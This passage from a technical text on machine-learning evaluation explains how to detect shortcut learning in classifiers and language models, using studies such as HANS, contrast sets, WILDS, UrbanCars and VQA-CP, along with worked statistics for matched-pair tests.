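Müller and Berens also varied the strength of the cue in training. For the digits, their methods for reducing shortcut learning did not substantially improve results on the inverted set until the cue matched the label in more than 85% of training images. At 98%, the best methods raised the AUC by 0.25 to 0.30. For the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%, so no single level of correlation is safe for every cue.

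The study is recent, but its networks are small and were not pretrained on other images. They were also trained to predict the cue as a second task, which may have encouraged them to encode it. The results show what the three test sets can reveal, but they are weak evidence of how much a large pretrained model would rely on the same cues.

### Collecting data from a new source

Rebalancing requires someone to have recorded the cue, whereas data from a new source can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected.

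*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets assembled for this purpose, each with a fixed split into training and test data that reflects a change a deployed model might face. One has 455,954 tissue images from five hospitals, and models must detect tumours at a hospital that supplied no training data. Another has 203,029 wildlife photographs from 323 automatic cameras, and the test photographs come from cameras absent from the training set.

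In other WILDS datasets, the training and test data come from the same groups in different proportions, and the score is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. One dataset combines the two designs. Models classify land use in satellite images taken after the training period, and the researchers compare accuracy across regions that all appear in the training data. One model was 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

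The 22.5-point gap is a good reason not to trust the model's average in Africa, but it does not show that the model learned a shortcut. The regions differ in their buildings and landscapes, and they may also differ in their number of training images or in how hard those images are to classify.

Koh and colleagues also chose datasets on which performance dropped substantially. They left out others, including street scenes from different places and restaurant reviews by different users, because the shift made little difference to performance. WILDS is therefore useful for comparing models under difficult shifts, but its average drop would exaggerate the effect of a typical change of source. Its published scores are for models from around 2020.

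Tests with artificial changes have the opposite strengths. Koh and colleagues accept that such tests isolate one factor and allow cleaner experiments, but point out that a model can perform well on artificially corrupted images and still fail on photographs from another dataset. A team that needs to know whether a model will work and why it fails has reason to use both kinds of test.

### Writing cases that defeat a suspected rule

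When testers suspect that a model relies on a particular rule, they can write cases where that rule gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) did this for models trained on the language-inference dataset MultiNLI. The paper's authors suspected that these models answered "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. By that rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor".

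Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage a model from predicting entailment whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. Of the 392,702 training examples, 2,158 support this rule and only 261 contradict it. A random test set of 10,000 examples with the same proportions would contain about seven of these exceptions. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle about half of the exceptions with a second crude rule about negation.

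The researchers built a test set called HANS to check whether models rely on word overlap or on two narrower versions of the same rule. One version treats any run of adjacent words from the premise as entailed, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The other treats any complete grammatical unit in the premise as entailed, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

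For each of the three rules, the test set has five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. Each template has 1,000 examples, for a total of 30,000. The nouns and verbs make every sentence plausible, so a model cannot succeed by rejecting absurd hypotheses. Every verb also appears at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each grammatical construction the test requires.

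The table shows how four models trained on MultiNLI scored on its ordinary test set and on the word-overlap part of HANS. HANS has only two answers, "entailment" and "not entailment", so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Ordinary test set | Overlap gives the right answer | Overlap gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 72% | 99% | 1% |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77% | 98% | 1% |
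| SPINN (uses a grammatical tree) | 67% | 96% | 2% |
| BERT (pretrained on a large amount of text) | 84% | 95% | 16% |

BERT also did badly where the other two rules give the wrong answer, scoring 4% for adjacent words and 16% for grammatical units. The separate scores show that it answered "entailment" almost every time. Its average over the six parts of HANS, about 55%, could by itself be mistaken for random guessing.

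The cases where overlap gives the right answer serve as a control. They use the same vocabulary and similar templates as the other half, so unfamiliar or unnatural sentences cannot by themselves explain why the models failed only on that half. To check whether it was harder, McCoy and colleagues recruited online workers, who did about equally well on both halves, scoring 75% when the answer was entailment and 77% when it was not. These scores were lower than the 92% that a similar group had scored on MultiNLI in another study. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS.

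These models date from 2016 to 2019, so their scores are not a guide to current systems. Even then, the failure could be corrected. After 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates were added to the training data, BERT scored almost 100% on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at about 84%.

BERT may have learned the templates rather than the intended rule. When the researchers left some templates out of the added data, BERT did well on some of those templates but scored 0% on passive premises that entail the hypothesis, which it had answered perfectly before. The added data still contained passive premises that do not entail the hypothesis, so BERT had probably learned to reject all passives. On an outside set of sentences about comparisons, training with the HANS templates raised accuracy in cases where word overlap is misleading, from 28% to 73% for short sentences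 but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### Keeping the cue and changing the answer

Templates produce tidy but artificial sentences. Another option is to edit real test examples just enough to change the correct answer. Each edited example keeps most of the original wording, including any cues, so a model that relies on those cues will tend to repeat its old answer.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) built contrast sets for ten language datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set consists of one or more edited versions of a test example. They might change a few phrases in a negative film review to make it positive. For a dataset of sentences about pairs of photographs, they might change "two" to "three" in a sentence or replace one of the photographs.

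Experts on each task, usually the dataset's creators, wrote the edits by hand. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples took about 17 to 50 hours. The experts did not look at a model's answers while editing, because they wanted to cover the task rather than the weaknesses of one model.

A theoretical result from D'Amour and colleagues supports this precaution. They showed that, for a simple kind of network, a small shift in the inputs chosen to hurt one trained network could triple its error but barely affect another that was equally accurate on P and differed only in its random weights. A test built from one model's mistakes could therefore make an equally fragile model appear robust.

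For four of the datasets, Gardner and colleagues also answered at least 100 original examples and their edited versions themselves. Nobody answered examples they had written.

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | Model's drop | People's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Perspectrum (arguments for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
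| Quoref (who or what a phrase refers to) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 15.1 | 6.8 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a new situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.2 | 3.0 |

The human scores matter most for Quoref, where people also scored lower on the edited examples. Subtracting their drop from the model's leaves a little over 8 points. This is only a rough correction, because an edit may not make an example harder for people and models by the same amount.

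The model's score fell most on DROP, a dataset of questions that require arithmetic and comparison, from 79.9 to 54.2. There was no human comparison for this dataset, and some of the edits deliberately added reasoning steps, so added difficulty may explain part of the decline. It cannot explain all of it, because the model did worse on edits that only reordered events (47.3) than on those that added steps (67.5).

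The researchers also reported consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. It was 77.8% on the film reviews. If mistakes on originals and edits were unrelated, we would expect about 79% (0.938 × 0.842), so here consistency adds little to the two separate scores.

In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last two words belong with the verb, whereas in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" they belong with the noun. A parser scored 64.7% on original sentences of this kind and 46.0% on edited ones. If its mistakes on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right about 30% of the time, but it did so only 17.3% of the time. It often got exactly one of the two right, as it would if it chose the same attachment regardless of the final noun. Its ordinary benchmark score of 95.7% did not reveal this problem.

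Gardner and colleagues emphasise that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". Failure shows that a model does not follow the intended rule near those examples, but a model that passes may still fail on edits nobody tried. The contrast-set scores, like the HANS results, come from models that are now several generations old.

### Keeping the object and changing the cue

In images, testers can often replace the cue without changing the correct answer. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs.

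A pasted image has rough edges and may contain traces of its old background, either of which could cause a network to misclassify it. The researchers therefore made two versions. In one, the new background came from another image of the same class, so a dog might appear against the background of a different dog photo, and in the other it came from an image of a randomly chosen class. Both versions involve the same cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much the network depends on the background's class.

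The table shows the results for two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other trained on only the images from the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| New background, same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| New background, random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Drop from original to same-class background | 13.9 points | 6.4 points |
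| Drop from same-class to random background | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

Both networks lost about 20 points between the original photographs and the random backgrounds, so without the same-class version they would look equally dependent on backgrounds. The same-class version shows that the background's class accounts for 14.3 points of the drop in one network and only 6.0 in the other. The rest came from the cutting and pasting, or from other differences between an object's own background and a substitute.

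Other networks showed the same pattern, with gaps of 6 to 14 points after training on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's larger number of images or finer classes explained the difference between the two ranges, but neither accounted for much of it.

They also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network choose the background's class. This figure shows how easily someone could fool the network on purpose. It is not an ordinary error rate, because the search could choose the worst of many backgrounds for each object.

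Training on images with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but somewhat lowered accuracy on the original photographs. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the task. Xiao and colleagues point out that people use backgrounds too, and that context may be necessary when an object is blurred.

Some testers remove the background instead, but the cut-out can still contain a cue to the label. A network trained on objects against black was about 23% accurate on images from which researchers had removed the object, compared with 11% for guessing. It had apparently learned to use the size of the gap. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places objects on black, white and random-noise backgrounds, so a tester can check whether a result depends on the choice of background.

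### Counting changed answers

Matched inputs also let a tester count how often changing the cue changes a model's answer. Suppose we take 200 chest X-rays and make two versions of each, identical except for the hospital token. In one version, the token comes from a hospital where most patients share this patient's true diagnosis, so it agrees with the label. In the other, it contradicts the label. Here are invented results for two models that answer only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia".

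| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both versions | 160 | 140 |
| Right only when the token agrees | 10 | 30 |
| Right only when the token contradicts | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong in both versions | 30 | 10 |
| Accuracy when the token agrees | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy when the token contradicts | 80% | 80% |
| Changed answers | 10 (5%) | 50 (25%) |

The two models have the same average score, but changing the token changes five times as many of Model B's answers as Model A's. If 25 of Model B's answers had gone from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right, its two accuracies would have been equal, and the token would have appeared to have no effect.

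The pairs also give a more precise estimate of the difference in accuracy. Let *b* be the number of pairs that a model gets right only when the cue agrees, and *c* the number it gets right only when the cue contradicts. With *n* pairs, the difference and its standard error are

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Both models have a difference of 5 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.0 points for Model A and 6.9 for Model B. With two unrelated sets of 200 scans, the margin would be about 7.4 points for either model, too large to rule out a difference of zero.

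If the token did not shift answers towards its own hospital's usual diagnosis, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way. All ten of Model A's changed answers went towards that diagnosis, and a split that uneven would happen by chance about 1 time in 500. For Model B, 30 of 50 did, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 1 time in 5. (This calculation is McNemar's test.) So there is good evidence that the token misleads Model A in a small share of cases. The edit changes more of Model B's answers, but there is only weak evidence that the token shifts them in a consistent direction.

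Model B might be reacting to any disturbance in the image. We could test this by replacing a patch of the same size elsewhere in each scan, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped side markers. If this also changed about 50 answers, the token would have no special effect. If it changed only two or three, the token would be responsible for most of the original changes.

If no answers changed across 200 pairs, the token could still change the answer in up to about 1.5% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. The result also applies only to scans like the ones tested and to the particular tokens used.

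### A procedure for designing a test

The following steps combine these methods. The example is a pneumonia model that a team wants to sell to new hospitals.

1. **State the deployment conditions.** The team writes down which hospitals, machines and patients the model must handle, and what must not affect its answers. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating such expectations explicitly enough for a test to prove them false. "The diagnosis must stay the same when the hospital token changes" meets this standard, but "the model must be robust" does not.

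2. **List candidate cues.** The team traces how each class entered the data, including who supplied it, which machines they used and what doctors had already done to the patients. Partial-input tests and explanation maps may suggest more cues. Gardner and colleagues advise dataset creators to release contrast sets together with a new dataset, before existing models can influence what they test.

3. **Build cases where the cue and the label disagree.** If the held-out data has enough exceptions, the team can select them to make balanced and inverted sets. If it can change the cue without touching the evidence of disease, as with a token, it can make matched pairs. For a cue that runs through the whole image, such as the type of scanner, it may have to collect new scans.

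4. **Add controls where they agree.** The controls should be as difficult as the other cases and go through the same editing. Radiologists can read both groups without knowing the purpose of the test. If they also do worse when the cue and the label disagree, the cases themselves are probably harder.

5. **Fix the metric and sample size in advance.** The team decides how large a difference would be unacceptable before it sees any results. To measure a difference to within 5 points when accuracy is around 80%, it needs about 500 cases in each of two separate groups. If changing the cue alters about 10% of answers, about 150 matched pairs are enough. Testing many cues also produces false alarms. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is a 40% chance of at least one, so the team should use a stricter level for each test.

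6. **Report the difference with its uncertainty.** For each cue, the team gives the accuracy where cue and label agree, the accuracy where they disagree, the difference and its margin of error. Matched pairs also call for the number of changed answers in each direction. The ordinary held-out score belongs beside these figures, so that readers can see how much of the model's success survives when the cue points the wrong way.

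## When out-of-distribution tests mislead

A pneumonia model may score well at a new hospital because that hospital uses the same tokens as the training hospitals, or badly because its scans are blurrier. Neither score alone shows whether the model relies on a shortcut.

### New data with the old cue

In extractive question answering, a model answers a question by copying text from a passage. Developers often train such models on the SQuAD dataset and test them on other question-answering datasets, assuming that a model that relies on a shortcut will do badly there. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* using ten models trained only on SQuAD. Five were among the most downloaded models of their kind, and the researchers trained the other five themselves.

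They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other datasets, then by reliance on five known shortcuts. The shortcuts are preferring an answer that shares words with the question, appears near the question's words, matches its rare keywords, has a typical length, or is the first name of the right type (such as the first person mentioned, for a "who" question).

The measure of reliance comes from *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2024). For each shortcut, the researchers split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it cannot, and measure how much accuracy drops from the first group to the second. They repeat this on random samples from each group and count only the part of the drop that sampling noise is unlikely to explain.

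Štefánik and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if one ranking reverses the other. Ten models make 45 pairs, and the pair counts below are calculated from the published ranks, leaving out ties. The last column shows how much accuracy a model trained on each dataset lost, on average, when SQuAD's shortcuts did not apply.

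| Test dataset | τ with the shortcut ranking | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in the opposite order | Reliance after training on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 40 | 4 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 39 | 5 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 38 | 5 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 37 | 6 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 27 | 16 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 24 | 20 | 3.2% |

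(The paper also gives 0.87 for TriviaQA, but its ranks produce 0.81.)

SearchQA and NaturalQuestions were worse guides to shortcut reliance than an ordinary in-distribution test. With only ten models, two unrelated rankings would often give a τ anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, so the order of the top four datasets means little. The gap between those four and the bottom two is hard to attribute to chance. SQuAD does have an advantage, because the researchers measured reliance on the same validation questions.

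One explanation is that the datasets share cues. Models trained on each of the other datasets also relied on SQuAD's shortcuts, and those trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA did so about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. A shortcut that also works on the new data can raise a model's score there.

Shared cues cannot be the whole explanation, though. TriviaQA was the best detector even though training on it strongly encourages these shortcuts, and NaturalQuestions was the worst even though training on it encourages them no more than training on SQuAD does. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that format matters. Passages in SearchQA contain markers between sections, and those in NaturalQuestions contain references within the text, so scores may mostly reflect how well a model handles this formatting. They did not test this by removing the markers.

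Mikula and colleagues applied methods meant to reduce models' reliance on a chosen shortcut. In many cases, reliance fell but so did accuracy on other datasets, while some models that came to rely more on a shortcut became much more accurate on other datasets. A higher out-of-distribution score is therefore poor evidence that a method has removed a shortcut.

The same problem affects image benchmarks. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that many datasets for testing models on new domains do not reverse the correlations in their training data. In the WILDS satellite dataset, for example, the test images are several years newer than the training images, but the link between region and land use need not have changed.

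Before relying on a new dataset, testers can check how often the suspected cue agrees with the label. If the rate is about the same as in training, a good score on the new data is little evidence that the model ignores the cue. If nobody has annotated the cue, testers can train a model on the new data and see whether it learns the same shortcut, as Štefánik and colleagues did.

### One cue tested, several in use

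A test can completely separate one cue from the label and still miss another. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built the UrbanCars dataset to study models that use two cues at once. Each image shows a car in the centre, an object to its right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, and a background, such as an alley or a forest road. The model must classify the car as "urban", such as a sedan, or "country", such as a truck.

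The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 1 image in 400. The test set has equal numbers of every combination.

The table compares ordinary training with the method that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds. This method concentrates on the group with the highest error and needs labels for the cues. Li and colleagues tested it with labels for both cues and with labels for only one. The "training mix" column weights the groups by their training frequency, and the other accuracies are calculated from the reported drops.

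| Training | Training mix | Only the background is wrong | Only the object is wrong | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| With background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| With object labels | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| With both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |

Training with background labels raised accuracy on images with unusual backgrounds from 82.3% to 91.8%, but lowered accuracy on images with an unusual object by 17 points. A team that tested only unusual backgrounds might conclude that it had fixed the model. Three other methods that used labels for only one cue also widened the accuracy gap for the other cue.

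Li and colleagues report each gap relative to accuracy on the training mix, so a weak model can look good if testers see only the gaps and not the accuracies. One method that received both sets of labels had gaps of only 0.3 to 6.3 points, but its accuracy on the training mix was 71.1%.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation for this trade-off, based on a simple linear model in which the intended feature and every cue cast weighted votes. To "cover" a cue means to train on edited inputs in which it varies at random, so that the model stops using it. If the intended feature has strength *s*₀ and cue *j* has strength *s*ⱼ, the model is right on a case whose intended feature is intact exactly when

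$$s_0+\sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered cues}\\\text{that agree}}}s_j-\sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered cues}\\\text{that contradict}}}s_j>0$$

Suppose the strengths are 2 for the car, 3 for the background and 2.5 for the object.

| Case | Nothing covered | Background covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree with the car | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Only the background contradicts | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
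| Only the object contradicts | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Both contradict | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The model initially gets cases with a misleading object right because the background helps outweigh the object. Covering the background makes the model get these cases wrong, but the total for the worst case still improves, from −3.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model covering more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, although individual groups can get worse. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern, since accuracy with both cues wrong rose in all three rows below the one for ordinary training.

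Alavi also tested the idea on photographs of birds with two cues, the background and a watermark. Covering the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on photographs where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Covering both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

Matched-pair tests can miss shortcuts when a model relies on several cues at once. In an experiment with eight artificial cues, changing one cue seldom changed the model's answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers detected no shortcut in three of five training runs, but measuring how far each edit moved the model's internal score for the two classes revealed all eight cues. If editing the hospital token leaves every diagnosis the same, the model may therefore still depend on the token together with other cues. Testers should also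 record changes in the model's estimated probabilities and try changing several cues at once.

Automatic editing can also introduce errors, because a program may alter the bird along with the background, and the automatic check meant to reject such edits may accept them. In the bird experiment with only the background covered, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the accepted edits had the wrong bird for their label. Alavi recommends auditing a random sample of accepted edits, which caught a faulty type of edit that would otherwise have lowered worst-group accuracy from 98.2% to 85.6%.

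This evidence comes from a recent single-author preprint, and some of its predictions failed in deep networks. In one experiment, groups that should have been unaffected by covering a cue lost an average of 8.5 points. Accuracy also fell gradually with bad edits, whereas the linear theory predicts a sharp threshold. The direction of the trade-off has better support because Li and colleagues had already observed it independently.

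### When developers aim at the test

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question and chooses from a large set of possible answers. Many answers are easy to guess without the image. For instance, the answer to "Is there a ... in the image?" is usually "yes". Researchers created the VQA-CP benchmark to penalise such guessing. They grouped the questions in an existing dataset by opening words and answer, then assigned whole groups to training or testing. As a result, if "yes" is the usual answer to one kind of question in training, "no" is likely to be the usual answer in the test.

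*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated a loophole in this design with a deliberately useless method that does not use the image. The method counts how often each answer follows each question opening in training, then picks an answer at random with a probability inversely proportional to that count.

Suppose 90% of the training answers to some type of question are "yes" and 90% of the test answers are "no". The method answers "no" 90% of the time, so it gets 82% of the test questions right (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The table compares its actual results with those of a standard model that does use the image.

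| Type of question | Standard model, VQA-CP test | Inverted guessing, VQA-CP test | Inverted guessing, held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 43.0% | 83.3% | 55.4% |
| Number | 12.2% | 49.3% | 11.1% |
| Other | 44.0% | 0.02% | 0% |

Random guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. It failed on the other questions because they have too many plausible answers.

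Developers could exploit the inversion without intending to. VQA-CP had no official validation set, so almost all developers used the test set to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Settings that happened to push answers away from the training pattern scored well, and developers kept them.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues showed that a large gain on an out-of-distribution test can overstate the improvement in generalisation. They penalised a model for giving the correct answer when it saw the wrong image. With the penalty strength that gave the best overall test score, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 55.4%. Almost all of the gain came from yes/no and number questions, while accuracy on the others went from 43.95% to 44.20%. On held-out questions from the training distribution, overall accuracy fell from 64.7% to 54.2%.

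Developers usually checked for such a loss by retraining their method on the original dataset, where the answers are more balanced, and reporting its accuracy there. This did not reveal the loss. Accuracy fell by less than three points, from 59.9% to 57.2%, because the retrained model had less of a pattern to invert.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues recommend also scoring the same trained model on held-out questions from its training distribution. This catches inverted guessing, but a rule could in principle pass both this test and the out-of-distribution test if it recognised which set a question came from. Here are four invented rules for yes/no questions, including one that is right 80% of the time because it uses the image.

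| Rule | Training mix, 90% "yes" | Known test, 10% "yes" | Unseen test, 50% "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Always "no" | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| "Yes" or "no" depending on which set the question resembles | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Use the image | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Only the third distribution shows that the rule using the image is best. It must be unseen, and developers must not know how its answers were shifted, or they could build that knowledge into the method. For future benchmarks, Teney, Kafle and colleagues suggest several test sets with different kinds and degrees of shift, so a trick that works on only one of them would be less rewarding.

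Several published methods developed on VQA-CP still did somewhat better than the standard model on the "other" questions, which are harder to game, and the researchers advise judging methods on those.

### Lower scores without a shortcut

An out-of-distribution test may contain harder cases or more wrong labels, or it may require a skill that the model could not learn from its training data. Any of these can lower the score of a model that has not learned a shortcut.

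Wrong labels alone can produce a substantial drop. If a share η of the labels in a two-class test are wrong at random, a model with true accuracy *a* has an expected measured accuracy of

$$a(1-\eta)+(1-a)\eta=a-\eta(2a-1)$$

For a model that is right in 90% of cases, 10% wrong labels reduce the measured accuracy to 82%.

Human answers are a useful control for difficulty. SQuAD's validation set includes answers from three annotators, so Mikula and colleagues applied their measure of shortcut reliance to the annotators and compared them with five models trained on SQuAD.

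| Suspected shortcut | Gap for the five models | Gap for people |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer an answer close to the question's words | 4.7 to 8.6 points | 0.3 points |
| Prefer an answer of typical length | 10.3 to 12.5 points | 13.6 points |

People did about equally well wherever the answer appeared, so the models' gap for distance probably reflects a shortcut. But people had at least as much trouble as the models with answers of unusual length, perhaps because the scoring requires an exact match and long answers have more chances to differ by a word. This makes the gap for length weak evidence of a shortcut.

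This also affects the later comparison of question-answering datasets. The model with the highest accuracy on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions had an average shortcut reliance of 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for the least reliant model. About four fifths of that difference comes from answer length. The overall rankings are less affected because they average the ranks for all five shortcuts, so length counts for one fifth.

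Another control is to change only the cue and see which wrong answers the model gives. Li and colleagues noticed that many training images of cartons in ImageNet have a watermark in Chinese characters, so they laid a similar watermark over every image in the standard validation set. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, which would not have happened if the watermark had only hidden part of each object. Across the 19 models they compared, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points, while accuracy on cartons rose by an average of 26.7.

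A control edit should resemble the edit being tested. When Alavi tested for background cues, the first controls were small pixel changes. Against these controls, 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type, appeared to reveal a shortcut. These false alarms disappeared when Alavi used placebo edits as the controls instead.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, use retraining to ask how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the cue. They train one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on rare combinations of label and cue, then compare the probabilities that the two give to the correct labels in the worst group:

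$$K=\log\frac{\Pr(\text{correct labels}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{\Pr(\text{correct labels}\mid\text{ordinary model})}$$

A high *K* means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. It was 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA, but −0.47 for NICO++, an image benchmark on which worst-group accuracy averaged only 37.8% across training methods. The low accuracy there seems to have little to do with the cue. However, *K* can also be low because reweighting failed to remove a shortcut, for example if the rare group had too few images to learn from. Calculating *K* also requires labels for the cue, and noisy labels make it less reliable.

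Different causes call for different controls, and more than one may contribute to the same drop.

| Possible cause | Control | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Harder cases | People answer the same cases | They do worse too |
| Wrong labels | Experts relabel a random sample without seeing the model's answers | The model's score improves with the new labels |
| Missing skill | Cases that need the skill, but where the cue agrees with the label | The model fails these as well |
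| Unfamiliar format | Familiar cases converted to the new format | The model does worse on the converted cases |
| Shortcut | Matched cases that differ only in the cue | Answers or probabilities move towards the class that the cue suggests |

Checking for a missing skill on cases where the cue agrees with the label can also mislead, because a model may get those cases right by using the shortcut, without having the skill. Training the model on some examples that teach the skill but keep the link between cue and label would help to distinguish a missing skill from a shortcut. If the model still fails only when the cue contradicts the label, a shortcut becomes the better explanation.

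### A different shift in use

Even a well-controlled test covers only some of the conditions a model will meet. Suppose a share ε of the cases in use are unlike anything in the test, and the rest follow the test distribution *T*. If *N* is the distribution of the untested cases, the error in use is

$$R_Q(f)=(1-\varepsilon)R_T(f)+\varepsilon R_N(f)$$

The test measures the error on *T*, but the error on *N* could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the model errs on 5% of test cases and a tenth of the cases in use are untested, its error in use is between 4.5% and 14.5%. If half are untested, the range is 2.5% to 52.5%. To narrow the range, the developer would have to test more of the conditions in *N* or avoid using the model under them.

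Alavi's method includes a formal guarantee with the same limitation. It gives an upper bound on a model's error after certain edits, allowing for edits that the automatic check wrongly accepted. The bound applies to mixtures of cases with one edit each, but not to cues that nobody edited or cases in which several cues change together.

A model may also succeed in a new environment by relying on a cue specific to that environment. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) includes experiments in which a strong artificial cue is correlated with the label in training, and the correlation is reversed in the test environment. Models trained in the ordinary way did worse than chance in the test environment. A reference model trained on data from that environment did extremely well, but it relied entirely on the reversed cue and would have failed if moved to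 another environment. A hospital that retrains a model on its own scans could likewise get an excellent local score that gives no reason to expect success elsewhere.

These limits and benchmark results both support starting tests from a stated deployment rather than a general standard of robustness. Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 training methods and found that the best method on Waterbirds was second-worst on NICO++. Scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated across methods, so their average would not measure a shared robustness. They advise practitioners to choose a method using the benchmark most similar to their own problem, with *K* as a guide to similarity. This is better than averaging, but two datasets can have the same *K* and very different cues.

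The main objection is that developers cannot foresee every change. A hospital may replace its scanner a month after the test, and a model sold to many customers has no single deployment. A company could also describe an easy deployment to pass. Broad tests on unfamiliar data sometimes expose failures that nobody thought to include in a specification.

These are good reasons to run broad tests, but passing one doesn't show that a model will work in conditions the test left out. A hospital needs to know how often the model will be wrong on its own patients, and an average over sketches, satellite images and film reviews doesn't measure that. It is more useful to state publicly where the model will be used, so that others can object if the description is too narrow, and to use broad tests to look for conditions that should be added. When the hospital replaces its scanner, the model needs to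 be tested again, because the old result doesn't cover the new scans.

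## Language models and trained agents

The classifiers discussed so far learned their task from a labelled dataset that developers could split into training and test sets. A large language model usually learns in several stages. Its developers first pretrain it to predict the next word in text from much of the web. They may then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of examples, and often train it again with a reward for good answers. Each stage has its own source of data, so "in-distribution" can refer to the data from any of these stages.

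### What counts as the training distribution

In the simplest case, P is the source of the fine-tuning data. For example, BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI after being fine-tuned on it, but this score did not reveal the model's reliance on word overlap, which was later found using HANS.

A benchmark can also be in-distribution because the model has trained on questions made in the same way. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) split several benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, on copies or rewritten versions of the questions in one half, and tested it on both halves. On the reasoning benchmark MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on the half used for fine-tuning and 6.5 points on the other half.

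Accuracy on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, which suggests that Olmo 3 had learned something specific to each benchmark, even though a gain on unseen questions normally counts as evidence of a general skill. This evidence is weakest for MuSR. Olmo 3 scored only 28% on the related benchmark, where guessing gives about 24%, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up there. Spiesberger and colleagues also did not identify a particular cue.

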